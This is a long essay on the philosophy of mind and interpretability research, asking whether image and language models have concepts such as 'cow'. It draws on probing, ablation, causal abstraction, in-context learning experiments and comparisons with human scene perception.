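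A hen that stops laying is still a chicken, so if GPT-3 went by eggs alone, it resisted one misleading cue only by relying on another. But its answers about the chicken and the worm are hard to call wrong, because we have no settled use of either word for something that looks like a chicken and lives like a worm. People also classify by purpose in some stories of this kind. In one study, people were told about a bee that scientists had altered to look like a spider. They classified it as a bee if it still made honey and as a spider if it spun webs.

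The raccoon case has a clearer answer. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) includes replies to Keil's story from two later models. GPT-4's reply was that the animal was still a raccoon because surgery hadn't changed its genetic makeup. GPT-3.5's reply was that it was both a raccoon and a skunk, which is a mistake if the words have their ordinary meanings. In another of Keil's stories, doctors rebuild a coffeepot to hold bird food, and both models classified the result as a bird feeder. This is reasonable, since being a bird feeder plausibly depends on an object's use rather than its origin.

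GPT-4 replied as we would expect of someone who has the concept of a raccoon and knows that animals and artifacts differ. But Han and colleagues report only one reply per model to each story, and they warn that the questions may have been in the models' training data. A model trained on descriptions of Keil's experiment could give the right answer about the raccoon and still misclassify an unfamiliar animal when given a misleading description of it.

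### Things that act out of character

Fiction can give a thing features that its kind normally lacks, without misleading anyone. Language models ordinarily prefer sentences in which only living things have feelings, but *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models* (2024), which used psychological tests designed for people, found that models adjust to unusual scenarios much as people do.

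Sometimes a single verb can change how a language model classifies something. *When Language Models Fall in Love* (2023) gave models sentences that treated an inanimate thing as alive, and examined which words they predicted next. The models sometimes predicted that the thing would laugh or be angry, and sometimes predicted something more typical of it, such as a telephone ringing. Verbs about mental states may be stronger cues than other verbs.

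A change in what a model predicts about a thing isn't enough to show that the model classifies it differently. For example, a model reading a story about an angry telephone may predict that the telephone will shout. It can make that prediction by accepting the story's premise, in which the telephone is still a telephone, without mistaking it for a person.

### What context does to a word's representation

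A prompt can also draw attention to one aspect of a word's meaning. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured what this does inside 23 models from six families, none of them trained to follow instructions. They put each of about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept", and into five others about the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or general knowledge.

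Let **r**(*w*, *c*) be the vector of activations at the word *w* in context *c*. The shift that the context produces is

**d**(*w*, *c*) = **r**(*w*, *c*) − **r**(*w*, neutral).

Hu and colleagues found that a context shifts different words in different ways, with no single direction accounting for more than about 15% of the variation among the shifts. Many methods for steering models add the same vector for every word, so they can't reproduce these shifts accurately. More concrete words tended to shift in directions closer to the average, and words with many close neighbors in meaning tended to shift less. These correlations were modest, mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 in size.

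The shifts still had much in common. Based on the spread that Hu and colleagues report, a typical shift lay about 40 to 50 degrees from the average direction, whereas unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would be almost at right angles. Knowing which words shifted in similar ways in one model also helped to predict how words would shift in another.

None of this means that a context turns one concept into another. Suppose that a probe reads off whether a word names an animal by computing **v · r**. The context changes the result by

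**v · r**(*w*, *c*) − **v · r**(*w*, neutral) = **v · d**(*w*, *c*),

which is zero if the shift is at right angles to **v**, however large it is. "Cow" could move a long way when the prompt turns to sensory properties and still be just as clearly an animal. And someone who thinks first about what cows look like and then about what sort of animal they are has been thinking about cows throughout.

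These contexts emphasized different aspects of a word more than they switched between its senses. A switch from flying bats to baseball bats would presumably move the vector further, and it should, since the word then refers to something else. Classifying the bat as equipment after such a switch would be correct.

Xu and colleagues found that the relations among concepts can stay stable when the context varies. They measured how similar the vectors for each pair of things were, with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. The similarities with one example had a correlation of 0.80 with the similarities after 120 examples, and with 24 examples the correlation was 0.97. A conceptual role theorist might see this as evidence that the concepts' contents stay the same too. But the examples in this comparison were all correct, so it doesn't show that the relations survive a misleading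 text. A follower of Fodor also wouldn't take the stability to settle what any of the vectors is about, because they could keep their relations to each other while their relations to things in the world changed.

### Stable states and the states that drive answers

A misleading text could change a model's answer without affecting the most stable representation inside it. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found this kind of separation between answer and representation for relations such as "opposite of" and "plural of", rather than for kinds such as cows. They tested four models on seven relations, presenting each in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice.

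They selected attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another, in two ways. To find heads that drive the answer, they scrambled the examples in a prompt so that they no longer illustrated the relation, then restored one head's usual activation and measured how much more probable the right answer became. The sum of the outputs of the heads with the largest effects is called a "function vector". To find heads that represent the relation itself, they looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts involved the same relation, whatever their format. The sum of these heads' outputs is called a "concept vector".

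The two methods selected largely different heads. In all four models, their top-five lists shared no heads, and their top-20 lists shared at most four. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. The states with the most influence on the answer therefore carried a lot of information about the question's format, which is irrelevant to the relation.

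Opiełka and colleagues then added the vectors to a model's activations while it read an ambiguous prompt. The prompt gave some examples of opposites and some of translation into French, and ended with a word such as "salty". Left alone, Llama 3.1 70B favored the French translation, with a probability of 49%, and gave "sweet" only 2%. The table gives the word or symbol that gained most from each vector for opposites, and the gain in percentage points:

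| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", 56 | "sweet", 49 |
| Open questions in French | start of a French word, 31 | "sweet", 54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, 53 | "sweet", 35 |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model more likely to begin an answer in multiple-choice style instead of naming an opposite. Concept vectors still made "sweet" more likely. Across all the tests, concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched, but more consistent effects when the formats differed. Format still had some influence on concept vectors, since those from prompts in the same format resembled each other somewhat.

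The model wasn't wrong to favor the French word here, because the prompt supported both readings. But if kinds work like relations, a text about a cow that is full of saddles and jockeys could push a model towards "horse". It could do this through states that mostly reflect what sort of answer fits the text, while a steadier state for cows stayed active. The answer would then be wrong, but the steadier state would not have misrepresented the animal. This possibility also makes it harder to identify the model's concept of a cow with its most stable state. The heads that Opiełka and colleagues selected for stability had little measurable effect on the answer until the experimenters amplified them, so the model may hardly have used the information they carried.

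## How can one test whether a state has misfired or means something else?

Suppose a unit in an image classifier fires for most images of cows and a few of empty meadows, but for hardly any of cows on beaches. A cow detector that makes mistakes and a faultless detector of some mixed category would fire on the same images, so we can't tell which one the unit is from a record of when it fired.

Testing more images, such as ones with swapped backgrounds, can rule out a simple candidate like *grass*, but one can redraw the mixed category to fit any new record of when the unit fires. We also need to know how the unit comes to fire and what the network does once it has fired. Engineers can change a network's internal states and run it again on the same picture, which nobody can do with Jones. They can therefore test by experiment whether a network meets some of the philosophers' conditions on representation.

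### Information, use and misrepresentation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes a test for each of three criteria for representation that many philosophers of cognitive science accept. By these criteria, a pattern of activity in a network represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to perform its task, and the activity could misrepresent the property.

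A probe tests for information. Let *Z* be whether a picture shows a cow, and **h** the activations in some layer. The information that **h** carries about *Z* is

I(*Z*; **h**) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* given **h**),

where H(*Z*) is our uncertainty about *Z* before we look at the activations and H(*Z* given **h**) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected error, measured by log-loss, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If half the pictures show cows, H(*Z*) is one bit, so an expected error of 0.2 bits guarantees that **h** carries at least 0.8 bits about cows. But the same layer may carry nearly as much information about grass, so this test excludes very little.

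To test for use, an experimenter changes **h** so that it carries less information about cows, and checks whether the network's answers get worse. Harding calls this an "ablate" intervention. It must make every plausible probe for cows less certain, where a plausible probe is one that might read **h** the way the later layers do. Probes for all other properties, such as grass, must make the same predictions as before.

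The answers must also get worse in the way we expect. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If we remove the information that the subject is singular, the probabilities should move towards 50% each. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its answers may be worse, but that doesn't show that it was using information about number.

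Harding proposes testing for misrepresentation with a "correct" intervention, which shifts the activations until the probes' outputs are closer to the property's true value, while leaving other properties alone. If the model's output improves in the expected way, the original activations had misrepresented the property. Suppose the language model BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can shift the activations towards "noun" and check whether BERT now gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical. If the activations carried no information about parts of speech, they couldn't misrepresent "waltzes", because they wouldn't represent it as any part of speech.

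### Correcting the beach photograph

Suppose a probe on one layer of the network that labels a cow on a beach "dog" reads "no cow". An experimenter shifts the layer's activations until the probe reads "cow", while a probe for grass still reads "no grass", and the network then labels the photograph "cow". By Harding's test, the layer had misrepresented the photograph.

One objection is that the test measures improvement by the labels people gave the photographs. If the state meant *cow in a pasture*, it was correctly off for the beach photograph, yet forcing it on would still produce the answer "cow" and a better score. The condition about other properties partly answers this objection, because forcing on a state that means *cow in a pasture* should also shift the reading of a probe for pastures. If an experimenter can change the reading for cows without changing the one for pastures, that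 is evidence that the state means *cow*. If the two readings can't be separated because cows and pastures always occurred together in training, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of them the state represents.

Harding doesn't present the criteria as a complete theory of content, and says they do little to explain why a state has one content rather than another. The experimenter also chooses the task, which sets the standard for better and worse outputs. Someone who thinks training gave the network only the function of matching labels could accept that a correction worked and still deny that the network had made a mistake about a cow.

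It is also hard to change one property and nothing else. A common method of ablation finds the direction **v** that a linear probe uses for cows and removes the activations' component along it, replacing **h** with **h** − (**v · h**)**v**. It then trains a new probe and repeats the step until no linear probe succeeds. If **u** is the direction for grass, one such step changes the reading for grass to

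**u · h** − (**v · h**)(**u · v**).

Unless the two directions are at right angles, removing the cow direction also changes the reading for grass. For instance, if **v · h** is 5 and **u · v** is 0.6, the reading for grass falls by 3. Directions for things that usually occur together may well overlap. Harding suggests penalizing any change in the readings for other properties and testing on inputs that have one property without the other, although no one can check every other property.

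Ablation can also miss information that the network uses. More complicated probes can sometimes still recover a property after linear ablation, and later layers might recover it too. The network may also have a backup way to compute the answer, so an unchanged output doesn't prove that it normally ignores the information.

One could also copy the activations from a picture of the same cow in a pasture into the network while it processes the beach photograph. This seems simpler, but Harding points out that it counts as a correction only if the network represented the pasture picture correctly, which is part of what the experiment was supposed to establish.

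### What causes a state and what it causes

Probes mostly provide evidence about what causes a state, while interventions mostly provide evidence about its effects. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes the same division among theories of content. Under information principles, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, while under use principles, it represents whatever the processing and behavior it drives are directed at. Chalmers thinks neither kind of principle is likely to give a complete theory.

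Chalmers thinks the possibility of misrepresentation, unlike Harding's other two criteria, is a condition that any adequate theory of content has to meet, not something that helps determine a state's content. This seems right, and it limits what an intervention to "correct" a state can establish. The experimenter must first choose the property that the state is supposed to represent, so success supports that choice but doesn't rule out that another property would have done as well.

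Causal tracing, a method for finding the states that produce an answer, relies almost wholly on how the model uses a state. Experimenters disrupt a language model's activations for the words "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer answers "Paris", then restore the original activations one place at a time to see which bring the answer back. They can then edit the layer they find so that the model places the tower in Rome and even advises people to fly there to see it. But the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. An experimenter who tried only prompts that name the Eiffel Tower would overestimate how much the edit had changed.

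Evidence about both a state's causes and its effects is stronger than evidence about either alone. A probe identified patterns in Othello-GPT's activations for a black piece and for a white piece on a given square. When experimenters replaced the black pattern with the white one, the model made moves that were more appropriate to a white piece there. A correlation between the patterns and the board wouldn't have shown that the patterns affect the model's moves.

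The two kinds of evidence conflict when only grass triggers a state but the state makes the network answer "cow". Chalmers suggests that information principles work better for perception and that use principles work better for abstract concepts such as democracy. This might favor interpreting the state as *grass* in an image classifier. But no further experiment on the unit would settle which theory to apply, which is a matter of judgment.

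### An algorithm with exceptions

One can also work out what a network's states represent from their place in the procedure the network follows. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) develops this approach using a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A simple algorithm checks whether the first pair matches and whether the second does, then compares the two results.

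A network implements this algorithm if changes to the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm. Let *L* be the network, *H* the algorithm, and *i* a change to the network that corresponds to the change ω(*i*) in the algorithm. If τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, we need

τ(Run(*L* with *i*)) = Run(*H* with ω(*i*)).

So if a state stands for the result of the second check, reversing that state should reverse the final answer. Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on this task implements the algorithm, though the relevant states are directions in its activation space rather than single units.

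Suppose a network follows the algorithm almost perfectly, but one pair of different objects puts it in the state that matching pairs usually produce, and it gives the wrong answer. The network seems to have misrepresented that pair as matching. But it perfectly follows another algorithm that has the exception built in. Under that algorithm, the state means *matching, or this one odd pair*, and is correct. This is a new form of the disjunction problem. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems possible only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate description of what a network does.

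They give two possible reasons for such a preference. The larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, so that the network moves towards the simple algorithm as an ideal. That reason doesn't apply to a frozen classifier that receives no feedback. The simple algorithm may also be a better guide to what the network will do next, because it makes a prediction about the next new case, which a list of exceptions drawn up after seeing the results can't do.

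This is a good reason to reject a mixed category assembled to fit the record. It helps less in choosing between *cow* and *grass*, because both are simple. The invented unit follows grass slightly more closely than cows, so *grass* leaves fewer exceptions to explain.

Testing the state on new kinds of picture could distinguish these possibilities. Geiger and colleagues say that a child who has learned to compare shapes and faces should also be able to compare arrows. If the child fails, the state represented sameness only within a limited domain. Similarly, if the unit means *cow*, it should usually fire for cows in barns and on snow, and if it means *grass*, it should fire for football pitches. This test can't rule out rival meanings that make the same predictions about the new pictures, such as *cow or plastic cow*.

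The approach also has a more technical weakness. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers may translate a network's states in any way they like, then, under fairly weak assumptions, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. Anyone looking for a separate state for cows would therefore find one under some translation. Many researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations, such as rotating the activation space. Geiger and colleagues think the appropriate restriction may differ between brains and networks and from task to task. If so, a claim about what a state represents is only as well supported as the choice of which translations to allow.

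### Unit tests for concepts

A unit test checks whether one part of a program does what it should. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) wrote tests of this sort for the conditions that Fodor (1998) set for concepts. Among other things, Fodor required concepts to apply to things in the world, combine into more complex concepts, and cause thought and behavior.

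Lovering and Pavlick tested five image networks on images of simple shapes, which belonged to 18 classes with invented names. A "dax", for example, consisted of ovals with clean edges in a horizontal layout. Other classes had rectangles or polygons, fuzzy edges, or a vertical or ring-shaped layout. Lovering and Pavlick used linear probes to read off features and the same kind of linear ablation as above to remove them.

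| Condition | What the test required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Labels change when the defining features change | About 98% correct |
| Common types | A probe that learned a feature from some classes recognizes it in others | About 75% correct in the harder version, better in the easier one |
| Modularity | Removing one feature leaves the others readable | Largely passed |
| Causation | Removing a feature stops the network from telling apart classes that differ only in that feature | All five failed |

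The failure on causation is puzzling. After ablation, the layout probe could no longer read the layout reliably, but the part of the system that assigned labels still distinguished layouts far better than chance. Removing more directions made the labels worse for every feature, including those that should have stayed intact.

Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks might have one state for "oval", another for "horizontal" and a third for "dax" as a whole, and that the label might depend only on the third. To check this, they probed successive layers. The features became readable before the classes, and the overall error rates roughly matched. But on individual images, a mistake about a feature mostly did not predict the corresponding mistake about the class until the final layer. They regard this as inconclusive, partly because both probes may have been guessing.

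They also say that they can't tell whether the fault lay with the networks' representations or with the ablation method. The networks and the method are both old, so the result is weak evidence about current models. It is still a useful warning that a feature can be easy to read and apparently easy to remove while the network's answers depend on something else.

Lovering and Pavlick decided in advance that "dax" means clean-edged horizontal ovals, and tested whether the networks' states were organized accordingly. Even a perfect score would therefore have left open what those states mean. When they made color a shortcut by giving 99% of each class its own color, networks previously trained on photographs still got about 75% right on pictures where color no longer indicated the class. The errors don't settle what the states mean either. Lovering and Pavlick point out that a system with explicit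 symbols could learn the same misleading correlation.

### Breaking the link between cows and the unit

None of these tests addresses Fodor's own answer to the disjunction problem, which is that wrong causes trigger a state only because the right cause does. On this view, empty meadows should trigger the cow unit only because cows do, while cows should trigger it even if empty meadows don't. One could test this with two interventions of the kind Harding describes.

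An experimenter would start with pictures of cows without grass and grass without cows. In an earlier layer, they would look for a change that stops the cows from triggering the unit but leaves the network's other information about grass as it was. They would then show the altered network the empty meadows. Next they would take a fresh copy of the original network, stop grass from triggering the unit, and show it the cows. Random changes of the same size would serve as a control. There are four possible results:

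| Do meadows trigger the unit after cows have lost their effect? | Do cows trigger it after grass has lost its effect? | What Fodor's condition implies |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Supports *cow*, with the meadows as false alarms |
| Yes | No | Supports *grass*, with the cows as false alarms |
| Yes | Yes | Supports neither, since the responses are independent |
| No | No | Supports neither, since each response depends on the other |

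The third row seems most likely for models like CLIP, where object and background contribute roughly separately to a label's score. If a meadow contributes enough to trigger the unit without a cow, removing the cow's contribution shouldn't change that. Fodor's theory would then give us no reason to say that the unit means *cow* or *grass*, though failing his test wouldn't prove that it means neither.

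The result also depends on where the experimenter intervenes. Painting over the cows in the pictures would leave the meadows' effect on the unit intact in any network, and disabling the unit would abolish the effects of both cows and meadows. Only a change between the picture and the unit is informative, and there may be several places to make it, with different results. To avoid the circularity that Fodor's critics complain of, we would have to find a stage at which grass leads to something like taking the scene for one with a cow in it, without assuming what that stage represents.

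Even a clear result in the first row would only approximate what Fodor claims. His claim is about laws, and a law that cows cause "cow"s covers every way they might do so. An edit blocks one route in one network, and the experimenter tests its effect on a sample of pictures. If cows could still trigger the unit in some untested way, the edit hasn't broken the law. The edit might also push the activations outside their normal range, so that the meadows lose their effect because the network has stopped working properly. And since the experiment uses only pictures, it can't distinguish cows from the patterns of pixels they produce.

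Retraining the network is a worse test, although it seems to break the link more thoroughly. Suppose we train a new network on the same collection without any cows. No picture will have the label "cow", so grass will never come to trigger that answer. If we instead remove the grass and keep the cows, the network can still learn to answer "cow". The link between grass and the answer therefore appears to depend on the one between cows and the answer, and not the reverse, even if the original network relied on grass for nearly every answer. This dependence is only historical, like that of Pavlov's bell on food, and Fodor's conditions exclude historical dependence. Smaller adjustments to the trained network avoid starting again from nothing, but they can alter many connections at once, including ones unrelated to cows.

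### Changing the prompt instead of the network

An experimenter can test a vision-language model without changing the network by adding worked examples to the prompt. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* to test whether models that make mistakes about unusual pictures lack the ability to get them right. A model shown a three-legged peacock and asked how many legs it has may answer "2". If it answers correctly after seeing examples that give the correct number of legs for other animals, it could presumably count the peacock's legs all along.

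Wang and colleagues tested models on 650 ordinary pictures and 510 altered ones, in which they changed the number of an animal's legs, its color, the shape of a traffic sign, the direction an object faced or the relative positions of two objects. Sixteen examples raised accuracy on the altered pictures by 27.2 percentage points for Qwen3-VL 235B and 15.1 points for the 32B version. On the ordinary pictures, accuracy rose by only 2.9 points for the larger model and fell by 1.6 points for the smaller one. If the examples had only taught the models how to format an answer, accuracy should have improved on both sets of pictures.

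Part of the gain could come from changed expectations. Where possible, half of the examples were also altered pictures, which is good evidence that the next animal may be odd too. For direction, all the altered pictures and none of the ordinary ones showed objects facing up or down, so the examples may have made those two answers seem more likely. But a weaker expectation of four legs isn't enough for a model to work out that there are three, so it must also get some information from the picture.

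Two further experiments support this. When Wang and colleagues replaced the pictures in the examples with blank ones, the 32B model's accuracy at counting legs was 28%, compared with 32% without examples and 54% with the original pictures. In the second experiment, they gave no examples and blocked the parts of the model's activity that seemed to encode the kind of animal. Accuracy rose by 14 points, and blocking the same amount of activity at random helped less. The model's information about the animal had apparently interfered with its information about the legs.

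It is harder to draw a conclusion when examples don't help. Examples didn't reliably improve models' counting of between 8 and 16 simple shapes, and Wang and colleagues reasonably infer that the ability itself was weak. But small models may hardly use the examples. In an easier set of tasks, shuffling the examples' labels reduced the largest Qwen3-VL model's accuracy from 81% to 58%, while the 2B version's stayed at about 64%. If a model like the 2B version fails to improve, it may have the ability but not be using the examples.

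Wang and colleagues didn't test whether models could tell what kind of thing a picture shows. One could test this by giving a model examples of animals in unlikely places before showing it the cow on the beach. If it then answered "cow", this would suggest that it originally had the information it needed but failed to use it. But that information might come from a different state than the one that normally produces the answer "cow", and the normal state could still mean *cow in a pasture*.

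## Does misclassifying in misleading contexts show that a model lacks the concept?

Someone who thinks that the network never had a concept of cows could argue like this:

1. In misleading contexts, the network often puts things in the wrong category.
2. A state that produces such errors doesn't track the category.
3. A system has a concept of a category only if one of its states tracks that category.
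4. So the network has no concept of the category.

There is good evidence for the first premise. Li and colleagues found that vision-language models miss obvious objects and report absent ones in unusual scenes. Misleading notes also changed most of the X-ray readings that models had got right.

The second premise is less secure, because a model can register an animal correctly and still give the wrong answer. Even if the error is in the state itself, the argument depends on what "tracks" means. If a state tracks cows only when it is active for every cow and nothing else, the second premise is true, but the third implies that Jones has no concept of a horse. If a state tracks cows when they reliably cause it in suitable conditions, Jones still has his concept, but the network may have its concept too. The argument needs a sense of "tracks" that rules out the network's concept without also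 ruling out people's.

### Does having a concept require sorting things correctly?

Fodor (2004), in *Having Concepts*, rejects the third premise if tracking means being able to sort cows from other things. He is attacking what he calls concept pragmatism, the view that having a concept consists partly in being able to sort things and draw inferences. On this view, having the concept of a tree might require recognizing trees and accepting that a woman who swallowed a tree swallowed something vegetable. His main opponent is the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. He also cites the psychologist Paul Bloom, who reports a consensus among cognitive scientists that knowing a word's meaning involves telling what it applies to from what it doesn't. Concept pragmatism is attractive because it is hard to see how someone who could never tell a cow from anything else would have the concept of a cow.

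Fodor objects to requiring people to make certain inferences to have a concept, on the familiar ground that nobody can say which inferences count. He has two further objections to requiring them to sort things.

One objection, from Fodor, is that abilities to recognize things don't combine in the way that concepts do. Nobody can recognize every dog, since some died long ago without leaving a trace and others might look exactly like cats. So having a concept can require recognizing only good examples in favorable conditions. An invented species, the night-flying bluebird, illustrates the problem. Daylight is best for recognizing blue things and night is best for night-fliers, but the best way to recognize this bird might be by a song it sings after dark. Someone could therefore be good at recognizing blue things and night-fliers without being able to recognize the bird. Yet anyone who has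 the simpler concepts can think about night-flying bluebirds. Fodor concludes that the simpler concepts can't consist in abilities to recognize things.

A defender could answer that the requirement applies only to simple concepts, and that we form complex concepts by combining simple ones. This seems to avoid the bluebird problem, but the defender would still have to explain what the concept of blue contributes to a thought about the bird, if not the ability to recognize blue things.

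Fodor's other objection is that the requirement is circular. If dogs bark and nothing else does, someone who has only the concept of a barker can sort dogs from everything else perfectly. To find out which concept they are using, we would need to know how they would sort silent dogs and barking cats. Experimenters test a classifier similarly when they swap the backgrounds of pictures. But Fodor thinks that even a complete record of such cases wouldn't be enough. Every possible triangle is a closed figure with three straight sides, so we couldn't tell from any figure whether someone was sorting by angles or by sides. The person has to sort things *as* triangles, which only someone who already has the concept can do.

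This objection is strong against defining concepts by how people sort things, but weaker against treating their sorting as evidence. It applies to people as much as to networks, so it gives no special reason to doubt that a network has concepts.

In Fodor's view, having the concept of a dog is just being able to think about dogs as dogs. Thinking about them only as Granny's favorite animals isn't enough. By this standard, neither a network's mistakes on beaches nor its successes in pastures show whether it has the concept of a cow. We need a theory of content to tell whether any of its states is about cows, and Fodor's theory starts from a law that cows cause tokens of "cow". He can deny that sorting is part of having a concept, but a state that no cow could activate wouldn't satisfy his conditions.

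His opponents don't have to accept the argument from error either. They require success only with good examples in favorable conditions, and a network that recognizes almost every cow in a pasture might meet that requirement. A critic would have to add that anyone with the concept must also recognize a cow on a sunny beach. That seems fair to require of a person with plenty of time to look, but it needs its own defense.

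Part of the disagreement may be about the word "concept". In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea treats it as a theoretical term with more or less demanding definitions. A less demanding definition might require only that a system can combine its representations freely, which could include young children and some computer systems. A more demanding one might also require working memory, control of attention and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Shea suggests saying which abilities we mean and what they explain. Neither definition directly requires accuracy in unusual places, though a system that monitored its own thinking would be more likely to notice its mistakes.

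### People also make mistakes in unexpected scenes

Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, tested how well 96 students could detect objects in line drawings. A student read the name of an object, such as "fire hydrant", and then saw a scene for 150 milliseconds, too short to move the eyes and look again. A dot then marked one place in the scene, and the student said whether the named object had been there. Some objects looked normal. Others broke one or more of five expectations by floating in the air, letting the background show through, being in an unlikely scene, being in an unlikely position or being the wrong size.

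The students missed 24.9% of the normal objects and 45.0% of the others. Biederman and colleagues also calculated a measure of sensitivity,

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who couldn't tell at all whether the object was there would score zero. The students scored 1.62 for normal objects, and 1.14, 0.78 and 0.54 for objects that broke one, two and three expectations. These figures combine all five kinds of oddity, so they don't isolate the effect of an unlikely scene. But a hydrant in a kitchen caused no more trouble than a hydrant on top of a mailbox in a street.

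An odd object didn't make normal objects in the same drawing harder to detect. Biederman and colleagues infer that the students had recognized the scene properly, and that their expectations about it had interfered with detecting the odd object or failed to help.

Others have argued that the scenes changed what people answered and not how well they saw. Davenport (2005), in *Context in Object and Scene Perception*, describes this objection, which comes from Hollingworth and Henderson. When the named object was absent, people were more likely to report it if it suited the scene, as a sofa suits a living room. Biederman and colleagues had averaged these false alarms with the ones for unsuitable objects. Some invented figures illustrate why that matters:

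| Named object | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ with separate false-alarm rates | *d*′ with the averaged rate (22.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the scene | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | 1.60 |
| Doesn't suit the scene | 65% | 15% | 1.42 | 1.14 |

With separate false-alarm rates, people in this example are about equally sensitive in both cases, but averaging the rates makes it look as if a suitable scene helps them see the object. Hollingworth and Henderson repeated the experiment and found that the effect disappeared when they used separate rates. They concluded that people identify objects independently of the setting.

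Davenport and Mary Potter tried to avoid this problem by not naming any object in advance. They showed people color photographs for 80 milliseconds each and asked them to type what they had seen. People named objects more accurately in settings where those objects are common. They did better still when the objects had no background, as did the model LLaVA. Guessing could explain part of the first result, since someone who glimpses a farm might guess "tractor". But *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) also found that a fitting context typically helped people recognize objects, while an unfitting one hindered them.

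This dispute matters little to the argument from error. The living room leads people who certainly have the concept of a sofa to give wrong answers, whether it changes what they see or only what they are willing to report. If such errors showed that someone lacked a concept, hardly anyone would have the concept of a sofa.

This reply is limited because the students saw each drawing only for an instant, while the cow on the beach was in plain view. A better test would show people and models the same pictures. Rajaei, Cichy and Soltanian-Zadeh (2025), in *Does Human-Like Contextual Object Recognition Emerge from Language Supervision and Language-Guided Inference?*, placed computer-generated objects in indoor scenes. They compared intact scenes with scrambled versions, which keep the overall mix of coarse and fine detail but lose the recognizable layout. People recognized objects better in the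 intact scenes, especially when the object was partly hidden, in a crowded scene or at an unusual angle.

Conventional image models didn't show this benefit. Models trained with language, such as CLIP, came close to human accuracy, and they were most like people when they used language to choose their answers. So a model that resembles people uses context. But a scrambled room doesn't suggest a wrong answer the way a beach does, so the experiment measures how much a fitting scene helps and gives only indirect evidence about how much a misleading scene lowers accuracy.

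Models' mistakes can also resemble human ones. Tousi (2025) tested people and models on partly covered photographs. The vision-language models, like people, gave wrong answers that were related in meaning to the right one, whereas the vision-only models tended to favor particular categories whatever the picture showed. We have less reason to doubt that a model has the concept of a dog if it mistakes a half-hidden wolf for a dog than if it often answers "dog" regardless of the picture.

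### Which errors count against a concept?

Relying on context is reasonable when it is usually reliable, and the invented sofa figures illustrate what this can look like. Suppose someone's visual evidence is equally good in every scene, and the scene affects only how much evidence they require before saying "yes". If they know that people usually keep sofas in living rooms, it is sensible for them to require less evidence there. They will then report more sofas in living rooms, whether or not a sofa is there, but their sensitivity will stay about the same.

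A test can still make this person look much worse in misleading scenes. They are right 82.5% of the time when the questions are about suitable objects that are present and unsuitable ones that are absent, but only 67.5% of the time when the questions are about unsuitable objects that are present and suitable ones that are absent. Li and colleagues' ORIC-Bench uses the second combination. A model could therefore score low on it despite detecting objects equally well in every scene, if the scene affects how readily it answers "yes". Checking this would require both hit rates and false-alarm rates for the same kind of pairing between object and scene.

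The number of errors is therefore a poor guide to whether a system has a concept. A better test is whether the errors become rarer with better evidence. Two judges who could study Biederman and colleagues' drawings at leisure rated the obviousness of each oddity, averaging about 9 on a 10-point scale. They could presumably see that there was a hydrant in the kitchen, so the students' errors probably came from having so little time.

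The evidence about networks is less reassuring. Cropping camera-trap pictures to the animal roughly halved a classifier's errors, but GPT-5 missed more objects in ORIC-Bench than in an older test even when the objects were large. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) reports that people are very good at recognizing objects in unusual poses, unlike deep networks. An unusual pose is a different difficulty from a misleading scene, but the result suggests that networks can fail even when the picture contains enough evidence for a person. If a model still called a cow a dog when the cow filled the picture and no beach was visible, the beach could not explain the error.

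Jones's ability to correct himself also matters. People get some warning that they should look again. In another experiment, Biederman and colleagues asked students whether anything was wrong with the scene. The more expectations an object broke, the more easily students noticed it, even though the same oddities made the object harder to identify. Several eye-tracking studies that Davenport reviews found that people look longer at an unlikely object, such as an octopus on a farm, than at a likely one. She points out that they may already know what the octopus is and keep looking out of interest or to fit it into the scene. But looking longer still gives them a chance to correct a mistake.

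An ordinary frozen classifier gives the same answer every time it receives the same picture, so a second look can help only if the picture is different, such as a close-up. A vision-language model can reconsider its answer, but asking it to do so may not help. Reasoning step by step slightly lowered one such model's score on ORIC-Bench, and models changed many correct X-ray readings when given accurate additional material. A second look therefore shows that a model can correct itself only if it changes mostly wrong answers and leaves most of the right ones alone.

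Suppose a system passes this test by changing "horse" to "cow" after seeing a close-up and withdrawing its prediction that the animal will neigh. It then seems to treat the close-up as better evidence about the same question. That would be hard to explain if its first state had meant *horse or cow on a dark night*, because a close-up of a cow gives no reason to withdraw that judgment.

Finally, one can check whether the misleading cue works without the object. The invented unit from the earlier example fired at these rates:

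| | With grass | Without grass |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 98.9% | 40.0% |
| No cow | 60.0% | 1.1% |

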